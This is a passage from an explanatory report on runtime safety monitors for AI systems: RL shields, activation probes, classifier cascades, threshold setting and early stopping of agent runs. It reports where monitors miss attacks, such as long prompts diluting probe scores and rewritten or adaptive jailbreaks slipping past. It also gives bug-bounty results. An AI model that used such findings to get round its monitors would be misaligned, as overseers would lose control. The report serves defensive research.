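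A shield can speed up learning because the agent wastes fewer attempts on failures. In one of Pranger and Könighofer's simulations, an agent had to reach a goal while an adversary patrolled a grid. The shielded agent quickly learned the way, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary reliably and its reward stayed low throughout training. In a second simulation, with slippery tiles beside lava, shielded agents earned high rewards early on, with only a few accidents. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava.

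Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found that their 2025 shield slowed learning slightly in most tests, and considerably in one where the agent had to reach the far side of a lava field. The unshielded agent learned almost immediately to go straight ahead, which was too dangerous, while the shielded agent had to find a bridge or a way around. The unshielded agent's speed is not a fair standard because ignoring the safety limit made its task easier. The shielded agent did significantly better in every test than agents trained with two methods that try to learn the limit along with the task.

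The worry is most justified when the shield is still learning. At first it can't distinguish a dangerous action from one the agent has rarely tried, and if it blocks both, the agent never collects the data that would show the harmless one is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let their agent take a random action 5 percent of the time, even if the shield forbids it. When they allowed only permitted random actions, the agent stopped trying new actions once it had found one acceptable route, and in two of the five simulations it missed better ones. The unrestricted random actions helped the agent find those routes, but they mean that the shield provides no guarantee during training.

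## Probes and small classifiers that watch large language models

A shield needs a model of the system and an exact definition of failure, and a company that runs a chatbot has neither. The company may want the chatbot to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, but no formula separates these from a student's questions about bacteria, so the monitor has to learn the difference from labelled examples.

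The monitors in this section are either external classifiers, usually much smaller language models that read the conversation, or probes, which reuse the watched model's own computations.

### How a probe turns activations into a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called the token's activations, which the next layer takes as input. Activations depend on the earlier text as well as the token itself, so "culture" has different activations after a sentence about bacteria than after one about opera.

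A linear probe multiplies each activation x by a fixed weight w, then adds up the results and a constant b:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The sum z is the logit, and the formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts it into a probability that the text is harmful. A logit of 0 means 50 percent, 2 means 88 percent and −2 means 12 percent. If there were only three activations (2, −1 and 0.5), with weights of 0.8, 0.5 and −1 and a constant of −1, the logit would be 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.4, which gives a probability of about 40 percent.

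Engineers find the probe's weights by running labelled examples through the language model, which stays unchanged, and adjusting the weights to reduce a penalty, or loss. The loss is −log p for a harmful example and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one, so confident mistakes are penalized the most.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a model computes its activations from the text it reads, so they contain no information beyond that text. With unlimited computation, a monitor that reads the same text could do at least as well as any probe. The probe's advantage is that a large model has already done most of the computation needed to interpret the text.

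### Why these monitors have catch rates and no proof

Harmless requests can look very similar to harmful ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their harmless examples included questions about how a famous data breach happened and requests to check code for vulnerabilities. Cybersecurity experts had to label these examples by hand.

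Some researchers label texts with another AI model. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted to find conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each text from 1 to 10, and discarded texts with ratings from 4 to 7 or with low confidence. Humans who checked the remaining labels mostly agreed with them. But these exclusions leave the tests with few borderline cases, where a monitor is most likely to be wrong.

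In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) judged the chatbot's answers instead. They counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many checklist points as an answer from a model without safeguards. Language models wrote the checklist and graded the answers.

Definitions like these are good enough for counting errors, but they depend on the judgement of an expert or another AI model. A proof of soundness would need an exact definition and would have to cover every text a user could write.

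### What a probe costs to run

A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition for each activation it reads, so a probe that reads every layer needs 2 × (number of layers) × (activations per layer) operations per token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate this for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters. They use 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, which gives about 377,000 operations. A classifier with 4 billion parameters needs roughly two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, about 21,000 times as many.

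The estimate that the classifier needs 21,000 times as many operations as the probe uses figures for Gemma 3 27B that are too low. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 1,416 million parameters for the table that converts each token into its initial list of numbers. The vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, which implies roughly 5,400 numbers per token. The released model has 62 layers and 5,376 activations per layer, so the probe needs about 667,000 operations and the classifier needs 12,000 times as many.

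The correction hardly matters in practice. Gemma 3 27B performs about 54 billion operations per token, and the probe adds around 0.001 percent to that, while the classifier adds about 15 percent.

Counting operations leaves out the time needed to copy activations to where the probe can use them. Gao measured this time for one layer of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. With one request at a time, each pass through the model took about 26 milliseconds, and copying the activations added no measurable delay. With eight requests at once, copying added 0.067 percent. The copied activations used 4 to 41 mebibytes of memory, depending on the length of the text. These figures exclude the probe's own arithmetic, and a probe that reads every layer has more data to handle.

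A probe can also score an answer while the model is writing it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues write in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a separate classifier adds a delay of at least one pass through its own layers.

### One verdict from many tokens

A probe can score every token, but the monitor has to combine those scores into one decision about the whole text. Suppose that harmless tokens have a logit of −2, tokens in a harmful sentence have a logit of 6, and the monitor raises an alarm if the mean logit is above zero. If a 40-token message contains a 20-token harmful sentence, the mean is 2 and the monitor raises an alarm. If the same sentence is in a 1,000-token document, the mean is −1.84 and the monitor misses it.

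Other rules give more influence to the highest scores:

- The *maximum* uses only the highest-scoring token, so harmless text can't dilute it.
- A *moving average* updates after each token: new average = α × (new score) + (1 − α) × (old average). The verdict depends on the highest value it reaches. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues set α to 0.5, so each new token counts as much as all the earlier ones together.
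- A *rolling mean* averages every run of, say, ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest result.
- An *attention* probe has a second set of learned weights that determine how much each token counts. If token j has activations xⱼ and logit zⱼ, the combined score is Σ aⱼzⱼ / Σ aⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q · xⱼ) and q is the second set of weights.

The table compares these rules on the same harmful sentence in documents of 1,000 and 100,000 tokens. The last column is for a harmless document of 1,000 tokens in which one stray token has a logit of 6. The attention probe gives 50 times as much weight to tokens with a logit of 6 as to the others.

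| Rule | Harmful sentence, 1,000 tokens | Harmful sentence, 100,000 tokens | Harmless, one stray token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.84 (miss) | −2.00 (miss) | −1.99 |
| Attention | 2.04 | −1.92 (miss) | −1.62 |
| Rolling mean of ten | 6.00 | 6.00 | −1.20 |
| Moving average | 6.00 | 6.00 | 2.00 (false alarm) |
| Maximum | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 (false alarm) |

The attention probe detects the harmful sentence in the shorter document but misses it in the longer one, where the harmless tokens together outweigh it even though each counts much less. Using the maximum token logit instead makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer, because any single token can cause one. If one harmless token in a million has a logit above zero, and these errors are independent, the maximum causes a false alarm on 59 percent of harmless prompts with 900,000 tokens, about the length of the long prompts in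 Kramár and colleagues' tests.

The rolling mean does best here because the harmful sentence is longer than the window. A harmful phrase of only two tokens would score −0.4, and the monitor would miss it.

Changing only how a probe averages its scores can make a large difference. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes to detect requests about biological weapons and compared them with classifiers of several sizes. A probe that used the mean did worse than their smallest classifier, which needed 0.6 percent as much computation as the model being monitored. A probe trained the same way but using a moving average at run time did better than a classifier that needed 2 percent, though not as well as one that needed 9 percent.

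Averaging over all tokens works better when the whole text matters. It was among the three best of the six rules McKenzie and colleagues tried, along with attention and a similar rule that gives more weight to high-scoring tokens. They suggest averaging did well because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it. Using only the last token did consistently badly.

### Training a probe to judge an unfinished answer

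Cunningham, Wei and colleagues wanted a probe that could stop a harmful answer while the model was still writing it, but their training labels applied only to whole exchanges between a user and the model. If two exchanges start with the same harmless paragraph and only one later becomes harmful, ordinary training treats that paragraph as harmful in one example and harmless in the other. This pushes the probe towards giving the paragraph a 50 percent probability of being harmful.

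They solved this by giving each position in the text a different weight in the loss:

weight of position t = exp(zₜ) / (sum of exp(z) over all positions)

A softmax-weighted loss gives the most weight to the positions with the highest logits. If the first half of a harmful exchange has a logit of −3 and the second half has a logit of 3, the second half gets 99.8 percent of the weight, so the monitor is barely penalised for treating the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises even a brief false alarm. If one position in a hundred has a logit of 3 and the others have −3, that position gets 80 percent of the weight, compared with 1 percent in an ordinary average. This heavy penalty suits a monitor that can cut off an answer after a single alarm.

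They also used logit smoothing, which replaces each logit during training with the mean of the last 16. A brief spike then has little effect, and the probe learns to detect sustained signs of harm. At run time they use a moving average instead, because it stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 gave worse results.

The probes were tested on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get a model to reveal dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each technique reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both reduced it most. The best probe, which read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, let about 1.4 percent of attacks succeed, and probes that read fewer layers let more through. But an attack counted as stopped even if the alarm came after the harmful part of the answer,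 so some of the attacks counted as stopped may have succeeded.

### Probes compared with classifiers

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared this probe with two external classifiers. They built the larger one from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small language models, and the other was about a third its size. They set all three monitors to flag 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe stopped more attacks than the smaller classifier and almost as many as the larger one.

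However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. WildChat represents general use, so setting the monitors to flag at the same rate there doesn't make them equally strict with biologists and chemists. The paper doesn't give the size of the difference, so it's unclear how much more often scientists would be refused needlessly.

The probe and the larger classifier also tended to make different mistakes, and averaging their logits stopped more attacks than either did alone. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a two-stage system combining them increases computation by about 1 percent, compared with 23.7 percent for the company's earlier classifiers.

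McKenzie and colleagues compared probes with language models of up to 70 billion parameters. They trained the probes, which read one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, on artificial conversations written by GPT-4o. The test sets were quite different from the training data and included medical notes, mental-health conversations and requests to use software tools.

The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, similar to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and used about a millionth of the computation. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes text scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

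But AUROC covers all thresholds, including many that would cause too many false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the best probe caught only 43 percent of the high-stakes texts, and the best language model caught 55 percent. Gao found a larger gap in a probe that had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 unsafe cases at its strictest threshold.

Individual words caused some of the errors. For example, the probe flagged a message from someone who had used an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". A few labelled examples from real use can improve a probe. Adding 32 samples from the same source as the test data helped noticeably, and with more samples the probes had a higher AUROC than the best language model. The researchers didn't give the language models the same extra training, which might have improved them too.

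### When new cases differ from the training data

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how well probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash work on prompts unlike their training data. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short single requests. They then tested the probes on long prompts filled with code, on multi-turn conversations, and on attacks that another model had rewritten to be harder to detect.

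The table shows error rates in percent. The rolling attention probe applies attention within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. The classifier in the last row is Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions.

| Monitor | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
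|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 13.6 | 16.8 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 14.2 |
| Attention probe | 0.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| Attention probe, maximum at run time | 44.0 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Rolling attention probe | 1.2 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2 | 7.0 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 35.5 |
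| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 |

When the linear probe used the mean of its scores, it caught 86 percent of short attacks but less than 1 percent of long ones. Testing only on short prompts would not have revealed this failure. With a moving average, the probe caught nearly all the long attacks, but it flagged about one in seven long harmless prompts and 75 percent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. With the maximum, it caught every long attack but flagged 44 percent of long harmless prompts.

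The rolling attention probe largely avoided both problems on long prompts, even though its training data contained none. Its overall error, which gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests, was 2.6 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.0 percent but cost more than 10,000 times as much to run. These figures have large uncertainties, so monitors with similar scores could easily change rank. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

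The new designs helped much less against attackers who adapt. The rolling attention probe missed 42.5 percent of the rewritten attacks, only slightly fewer than the simplest probe and about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes that missed few of these attacks also raised far more false alarms elsewhere. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

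The true miss rates may be even higher, because the test used a fixed set of attacks and a determined attacker can look for cases it left out. A barrier-certificate proof, by contrast, holds no matter what the main controller does.

### Preparing a probe and keeping it up to date

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained their probes on about 70,000 labelled prompts, half of them harmful. Language models wrote the prompts from a description of what the monitor should allow and forbid. This avoids labelling by hand, but any gaps in the description carry over to the probe. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that training their probe on more than about a quarter of their dataset didn't improve it.

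Activations also take up far more space than text. A prompt of a million tokens has several billion activations in a single layer, so Kramár and colleagues could not fit their long training set into the memory of their AI chips. Moving the data in and out made training on long prompts 22 times as expensive. As the table shows, the rolling attention probe achieved similar results on long prompts without that expense. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues recalculated activations during training instead of storing them, which was faster than moving saved copies. They could also train several probes at once on the same activations.

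Finding a good design takes further work. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on separate validation data, which lowered the overall error by 0.8 percentage points on average. Design mattered more, and typical errors ranged from 6.4 percent for the linear probe with a mean to 2.5 percent for the best design. They also had an automated system try about 2,500 designs, and the best of these had a similar error.

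A probe may need rechecking after each update to the watched model, because it relies entirely on the model's activations and an update can change what they mean. The microgrid's switching rule, by contrast, stayed valid when engineers retrained the neural network. An external classifier is less affected by updates because it reads only text, though an updated model may write differently.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models, then updated the models in 12 ways without changing the probes. Some updates used quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The others used fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples.

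Quantisation did little harm to the probes. It lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9 percent of cases, and no probe fell below 0.70, the threshold under which Duan considered a probe unusable. Fine-tuning lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the method, and made about 14 percent of the probes unusable.

The effect also depended on what the probe detected. Across all the updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57 percent of cases for probes that detect personal information, compared with 8 percent for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that merely look unsafe. Small drops in AUROC could hide larger losses in catch rate. For probes that detect high-stakes requests, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.014, but at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent the median catch rate fell by almost 12 percentage points.

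Fine-tuning usually left the relevant information in the activations but changed how the model represented it. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models recovered most of their performance. In a smaller set of tests, Duan repaired all 111 degraded probes without retraining or labels by realigning the new activations with the old ones. Checking that a repair worked still requires labelled examples, but the owners can reuse the original test set.

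## Cascades that send only doubtful cases to a costlier check

A probe adds almost no computation to running a language model, but Anthropic's probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did. A cascade uses the probe to score every exchange and runs the classifier only on those with suspicious scores.

### What a cascade costs

The average cost of a two-stage cascade is

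cost per case = first-stage cost + share escalated × second-stage cost.

Before they used probes, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic built a cascade from two classifiers. The first used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10 percent of exchanges to it. The cascade therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the second classifier on every exchange. The first classifier accounted for 77 percent of the cascade's compute because it ran on every exchange.

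Tuning the second stage therefore saves little. Halving the escalated share would lower the total only from 0.43 to 0.38, while replacing the first classifier with a probe would lower it to 0.10. Anthropic's production system uses a probe first and escalates only 5.5 percent of traffic, so the formula gives a total of 0.055, about an eighth of 0.43. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also report a roughly eightfold reduction.

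### What the first stage lets through

If the first stage passes a harmful exchange, nothing checks it again. Suppose the first stage alone catches 95 percent of attacks, the second alone catches 90 percent, and the cascade refuses an exchange only if both stages flag it. Out of 1,000 attacks, the first stage misses 50, and the second would miss 100 if it checked all 1,000.

- If the second stage would also have missed all 50 of the first stage's misses, the cascade catches 900.
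- If the two stages make their errors independently, it catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5 percent, or 855.
- If they never miss the same attack, it catches only 850.

A cascade of this kind can't catch more attacks than its weaker stage does. It also limits false alarms, since both stages have to flag a harmless exchange before the user sees a refusal. A false alarm in the first stage alone only uses some extra computation.

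Engineers therefore set the first threshold low. If the stages' errors are independent and a lower threshold raises the first stage's catch rate from 95 to 99.5 percent, the cascade's catch rate rises from 85.5 to 89.6 percent. Anthropic's engineers chose a threshold at which the first classifier flagged the vast majority of their recorded attacks. That cascade escalated about 1,000 out of every 10,000 exchanges and refused about four.

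A low threshold also makes a mediocre probe useful. The probes that McKenzie and colleagues tested caught too little to work alone at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. They caught far more at rates of 20 to 40 percent, where the researchers suggest using them as a first filter. But if nearly all traffic is harmless, the second stage has to read 20 to 40 percent of it, so the cascade reduces compute by a factor of five at most.

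A cascade can be sound for physical systems. In the emergency brake example, a car travelling at 80 km/h with an obstacle more than 64 metres away could still stop after the next decision, even on a wet road. The monitor therefore needs to estimate how slippery the road is only at shorter distances. The distance check never passes a dangerous state, so the cascade is sound as long as the second check is, and the extra computation only removes false alarms. A similar first stage for a chatbot would need a set of texts that somebody had proved harmless.

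### Averaging the two scores

In Anthropic's production system, the classifier doesn't simply overrule the probe. For escalated exchanges, the system combines their logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit.

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2. With a threshold of zero, the system would refuse an exchange that the classifier alone would have allowed.

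Averaging two scores helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If the errors are independent and similar in size, they partly cancel, and the average's typical error is about 71 percent of either score's. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their two external classifiers ranked attacks similarly and that combining them helped only a little. The probe's ranking differed more from the larger classifier's, which helps explain why averaging those two worked best. The researchers chose the weights for this comparison on the same attacks they used to measure the result, which inflates it somewhat, but equal weights did almost as well.

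When the cascade averages the two scores, the classifier's catch rate no longer limits it, because the probe's score can get a case flagged that the classifier alone would have missed. The probe's catch rate still limits the cascade, because the classifier never checks an exchange that the probe doesn't escalate.

### Four versions of Anthropic's system

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared four designs. The last-generation system used one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer. The exchange classifier replaced both with one larger classifier that reads the request and answer together. The two-stage cascade put a smaller exchange classifier in front of a newer one. The production system uses a probe as its first stage. The table shows computation relative to the last-generation system, which is set at 100.

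| System | Computation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cascade explains only part of the drop from 150 to 27.8. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues attribute a threefold reduction to the newer second-stage classifier alone, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade and other changes. The further drop to 3.5 came from the probe and the lower escalation rate.

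The vulnerabilities come from a programme that paid outsiders up to $35,000 for breaking the system. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got harmful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The vulnerability rate is the number of successful attack methods per attempt, so it isn't a miss rate.

The production system has the lowest rate of discovered vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on a single discovery. At the two-stage cascade's rate, testers would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 48 percent chance of finding no more than one. At the last generation's rate, that chance would have been about 12 percent. These figures treat attempts as independent, but testers refine their earlier attempts, which makes the comparison even less certain. The protected model, the rewards and half of the questions also changed between tests.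 The results give no sign that the savings made the system easier to break, but they don't establish that it became harder.

In an estimated 1,736 hours, no participant found an attack on the production system that worked on all eight questions. Participants in the programme found no such attack on the two-stage cascade either, but outside experts did find universal attacks on it, with much effort and automated tools. One group's failure to find an attack therefore doesn't show that a more skilled group would also fail.

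The production system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on it. That rate is slightly higher than the two-stage cascade's, so the last round of savings may have added about one refusal per 7,000 exchanges, though the two measurements come from different periods.

In 2025, Anthropic published a much higher refusal rate, 0.38 percent, for its original system. The 0.073 percent in the table is for a new implementation of the same design. Its developers set the thresholds to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat conversations, then measured refusals during its first week on production traffic. The production system refuses 87 percent less often than the original system but only about a third less often than the new implementation. The one-third reduction is a better measure of what the production system's new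 design achieved, because the 87 percent reduction also reflects different settings and traffic.

### Letting the probe settle the clear cases

Google's cascade for Gemini has two thresholds. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe alone classifies a prompt as harmless if it scores below the lower threshold and as an attack if it scores above the upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the prompts that score in between.

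The cascade can now catch more attacks than Flash alone, because the probe can raise an alarm without confirmation from the second stage. Suppose that out of 1,000 attacks, 700 score above the upper threshold, 250 between the two thresholds and 50 below the lower one. If Flash catches 90 percent of any group, the cascade catches 700 + 225 = 925 attacks, compared with 900 for Flash alone. However, the probe's most confident false alarms also stand, because the cascade doesn't send them to Flash.

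To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues sort validation prompts by probe score and start with Flash judging all of them. They then move prompts to the probe from either end of the list, each time choosing the end that adds the least error per Flash call avoided. The error may fall at first, because the probe is right about some prompts that Flash gets wrong.

At the best setting, Flash judged about 8 percent of cases, and the cascade had a lower error than the 2.04 percent of Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. With 8 percent of cases going to Flash, however, the cost formula gives about one twelfth. The formula assumes that escalated cases are of average length, but some test prompts ran to 900,000 tokens, so the escalated ones may have been shorter than average. An appendix to the paper also puts the escalated share at about 3 percent, which would bring the formula's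 result closer to one fiftieth.

Flash gave better results as the second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending, even though the comparison didn't count the cost of Pro's reasoning tokens.

### When a cascade beats its costly stage

If Flash, the better monitor, had judged a random 8 percent of prompts, the error would have been 0.92 × 2.64 + 0.08 × 2.04 = 2.59 percent, barely below the probe's own 2.64. The cascade can do better than Flash alone only if the probe's errors are concentrated between the two thresholds and the probe is right about some of the clear cases that Flash gets wrong. The results fit this explanation, since deferring more prompts lowered the error up to a point and then raised it.

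However, the 95 percent confidence intervals of most settings overlap, so the results don't confirm that the cascade beats Flash. The probe's interval reflects how much the result might change if the researchers trained another 100 probes and picked the best, while Flash's reflects the limited number of test prompts. Kramár and colleagues combined the two intervals using the random-mixture formula above, which ignores how the cascade selects its cases. They also used the test data to find the best setting, which slightly favours the cascade.

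McKenzie and colleagues tested the same idea with a range of language models as the second stage. They sent the language model the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the two scores. Most of these cascades had a higher AUROC than either part alone, even when the language model was weaker than the probe, but no cascade surpassed the strongest monitor, Llama-3.3-70B. A probe can correct a monitor of similar quality, but a much better monitor makes few errors that the probe would catch.

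The savings are less open to doubt. A cascade that sent 40 percent of cases to a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters did as well as running that model on every case. But selecting cases around the median score suits McKenzie and colleagues' test sets, where half the texts were high-stakes and the median therefore lay near the boundary between high-stakes and other texts. In ordinary traffic, where perhaps one text in a thousand is dangerous, the median is the score of a typical harmless text, so a deployed cascade would have to escalate cases near the alarm threshold instead.

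Anthropic also found that a cascade of the probe and the larger classifier stopped more recorded attacks than the classifier alone, with a hundredth of the computation. The implied saving is smaller on production traffic, where the cascade sent 5.5 percent of exchanges to the classifier, which would take about an eighteenth of the computation needed to run the classifier on every exchange.

### A probe that computes more only for unclear inputs

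All the stages of a cascade can sit inside one probe, without a second language model. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes such a probe, called a truncated polynomial classifier. It starts with a linear probe, which adds up the contributions of individual activations and so can't capture cases where two of them signal harm only when they occur together. The classifier can add terms for pairs of activations, then for groups of three, four and five.

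Covering every pair would take far too many weights, since Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 activations per layer and therefore almost 29 million ordered pairs. The classifier instead calculates 64 weighted sums of the activations, raises each to the power k, and adds them up with another set of weights:

term of order k = λ₁(u₁ · x)ᵏ + λ₂(u₂ · x)ᵏ + … + λ₆₄(u₆₄ · x)ᵏ

Here x is the list of activations, averaged over the prompt, and the λ and u terms are learned weights that differ for each order. The linear probe has 5,377 weights, and the full classifier has about 1.38 million.

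After each term, the classifier converts its running total into a probability that the prompt is harmful and stops if the answer is clear. Most prompts need only the linear score. Suppose the classifier stops when the probability is below 10 percent or above 90 percent. A prompt with a linear score of 0.4 has a 60 percent probability of being harmful, so the classifier computes the second-order term. If that adds 0.8, the probability rises to 77 percent, which is still unclear. If the third-order term then adds 1.5, the probability reaches 94 percent, and the classifier raises an alarm and stops.

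This works only if the classifier gives sensible answers at every stopping point. Oldfield and colleagues train the linear probe first, freeze its weights, train the second-order term to improve on it, then repeat this for each higher-order term. When they trained all the terms together, the shortened versions were unreliable.

The adaptive version often matched the full classifier while using only slightly more weights on average than a linear probe. But the full classifier was only slightly better than the linear probe overall. Across four language models, it raised F1, which combines the catch rate with the share of alarms that are correct, by 0.04 to 1.35 percentage points, although accuracy on some types of harm improved by almost 10 points. Extra terms sometimes made the results worse. The adaptive version also saves little computation in absolute terms, because even the full classifier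 uses its 1.38 million weights only once per prompt, while the language model uses billions for every token.

### Stopping agent runs that are going to fail

*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a cascade that uses low-compute checks to catch wasted work rather than harmful requests. AI agents often continue for many rounds after they have misunderstood a task or started to repeat themselves. The cascade places a probe at each of the first six rounds to predict whether the run will fail, and any of the six can end the run.

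The main danger here is a false alarm, which stops a run that would have succeeded. Ruan and colleagues therefore set a target for recall, which they define as the share of eventually successful runs that pass every check. A single alarm ends a run, so false alarms add up across checks. If two checks each pass 98 percent of successful runs, together they pass 98 percent if they stop the same runs, but only 96 percent if they stop different ones. Six such checks could lower the share to 88 percent.

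Giving every check the same strict limit wastes most of the possible savings, because some rounds are much more informative than others. Ruan and colleagues instead search for the best way to divide the permitted losses:

1. They choose a minimum pass rate for each round from six options, which gives 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations.
2. For each combination, they set the six thresholds on calibration runs with known outcomes.
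3. They simulate the whole cascade on separate validation runs and discard any combination whose recall is less than two percentage points above the target.
4. They keep the combination that saves the most tokens, or stop no runs at all if none qualifies.

Tests of this approach used a crafting game and a simulated online shop, with three small language models. At a recall target of 90 percent, the best result saved 60.2 percent of generated tokens, compared with 40.1 percent for the best single check. At 95 percent, the same model and game gave savings of 45.0 and 25.8 percent. The weakest result at the 90 percent target was a saving of 24.7 percent. After allowing for the lost successes, the best result at 90 percent used about 44 percent as many tokens per successful run as before (0.398/0.90).

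Average recall stayed close to the target in every setting, but individual trials varied. When the researchers repeated one experiment with 20 different splits of the data, recall fell below the target in up to four of them, and in up to 12 when they left out the two-point margin. A formal guarantee requires fresh data. Certifying 98 percent recall with 95 percent confidence takes 149 successful runs, and 99 percent takes 299, even if the finished cascade stops none of them.

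On a harder set of household tasks, one model succeeded in only 106 of 477 runs. With so few successes to calibrate on, the cascade stopped hardly any runs and saved 2 to 4 percent of tokens. Stopping fewer runs when data is scarce is a sensible default for saving money, but a safety monitor that raised fewer alarms whenever it lacked data would let failures through.

The probes also have to earn back the cost of preparing them. Ruan and colleagues calculate the number of runs needed to break even as

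N = preparation cost / (share saved × average cost of a run − monitoring cost per run).

Suppose preparation takes as much compute as 1,600 ordinary runs, for instance because the developer collects 800 runs and replays them all to extract the activations. If the cascade saves 45 percent of each run and monitoring uses 1 percent, it breaks even after 1,600/0.44, or about 3,600 runs. With a saving of 13.6 percent, the lowest in the tests at the 95 percent target, it takes about 12,700. Certification raises the break-even point further, because a model that succeeds 22 percent of the time needs about 1,350 runs to produce 299 successes. If monitoring uses more compute than the cascade saves, the cascade never breaks even. Ruan and colleagues measured savings only in tokens and read the activations from replayed runs, so the delay and monitoring overhead in a live system are still unknown.

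## Choosing an alarm threshold and certifying its error rates

Somebody has to choose the threshold for every probe and classifier. Lowering it catches more failures but also flags more harmless cases. Suppose a monitor scores 100 harmful messages and 10,000 harmless ones, with these results:

| Threshold | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 55 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 80 | 50 |
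| 0.50 | 95 | 600 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.50 catches 15 more harmful messages and adds 550 false alarms. This is worthwhile only if a miss does at least 37 times as much damage as a false alarm. If harmful messages were a thousand times rarer, a miss would have to do about 37,000 times as much. Designers who can't put numbers on the damage can instead set the highest false-alarm rate they will accept and choose the lowest threshold that stays within it.

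### Why a high AUROC can mislead

AUROC, the chance that a random harmful case outscores a random harmless one, can rank monitors in the wrong order for a strict false-alarm budget. Take two imaginary monitors:

- Monitor A scores every harmful case above 95 percent of the harmless ones but below the other 5 percent. Its AUROC is 0.95.
- Monitor B scores 80 percent of harmful cases above every harmless one, and can't distinguish the rest from harmless cases at all. Its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

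With a false-alarm budget of 1 percent, monitor A catches nothing and monitor B catches about 80 percent.

Gao found a milder version of this reversal with a real probe, which predicted whether a language model would refuse a request. Training the probe to do well only at false-alarm rates up to 10 percent lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But with a 10 percent limit on false alarms, it caught 81.1 percent of refusals instead of 77.8 and raised fewer false alarms. The training method is still unproven, because Gao tried it after seeing the test results and a version aimed at a 5 percent limit lowered the catch rate.

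### Why most alarms are false when failures are rare

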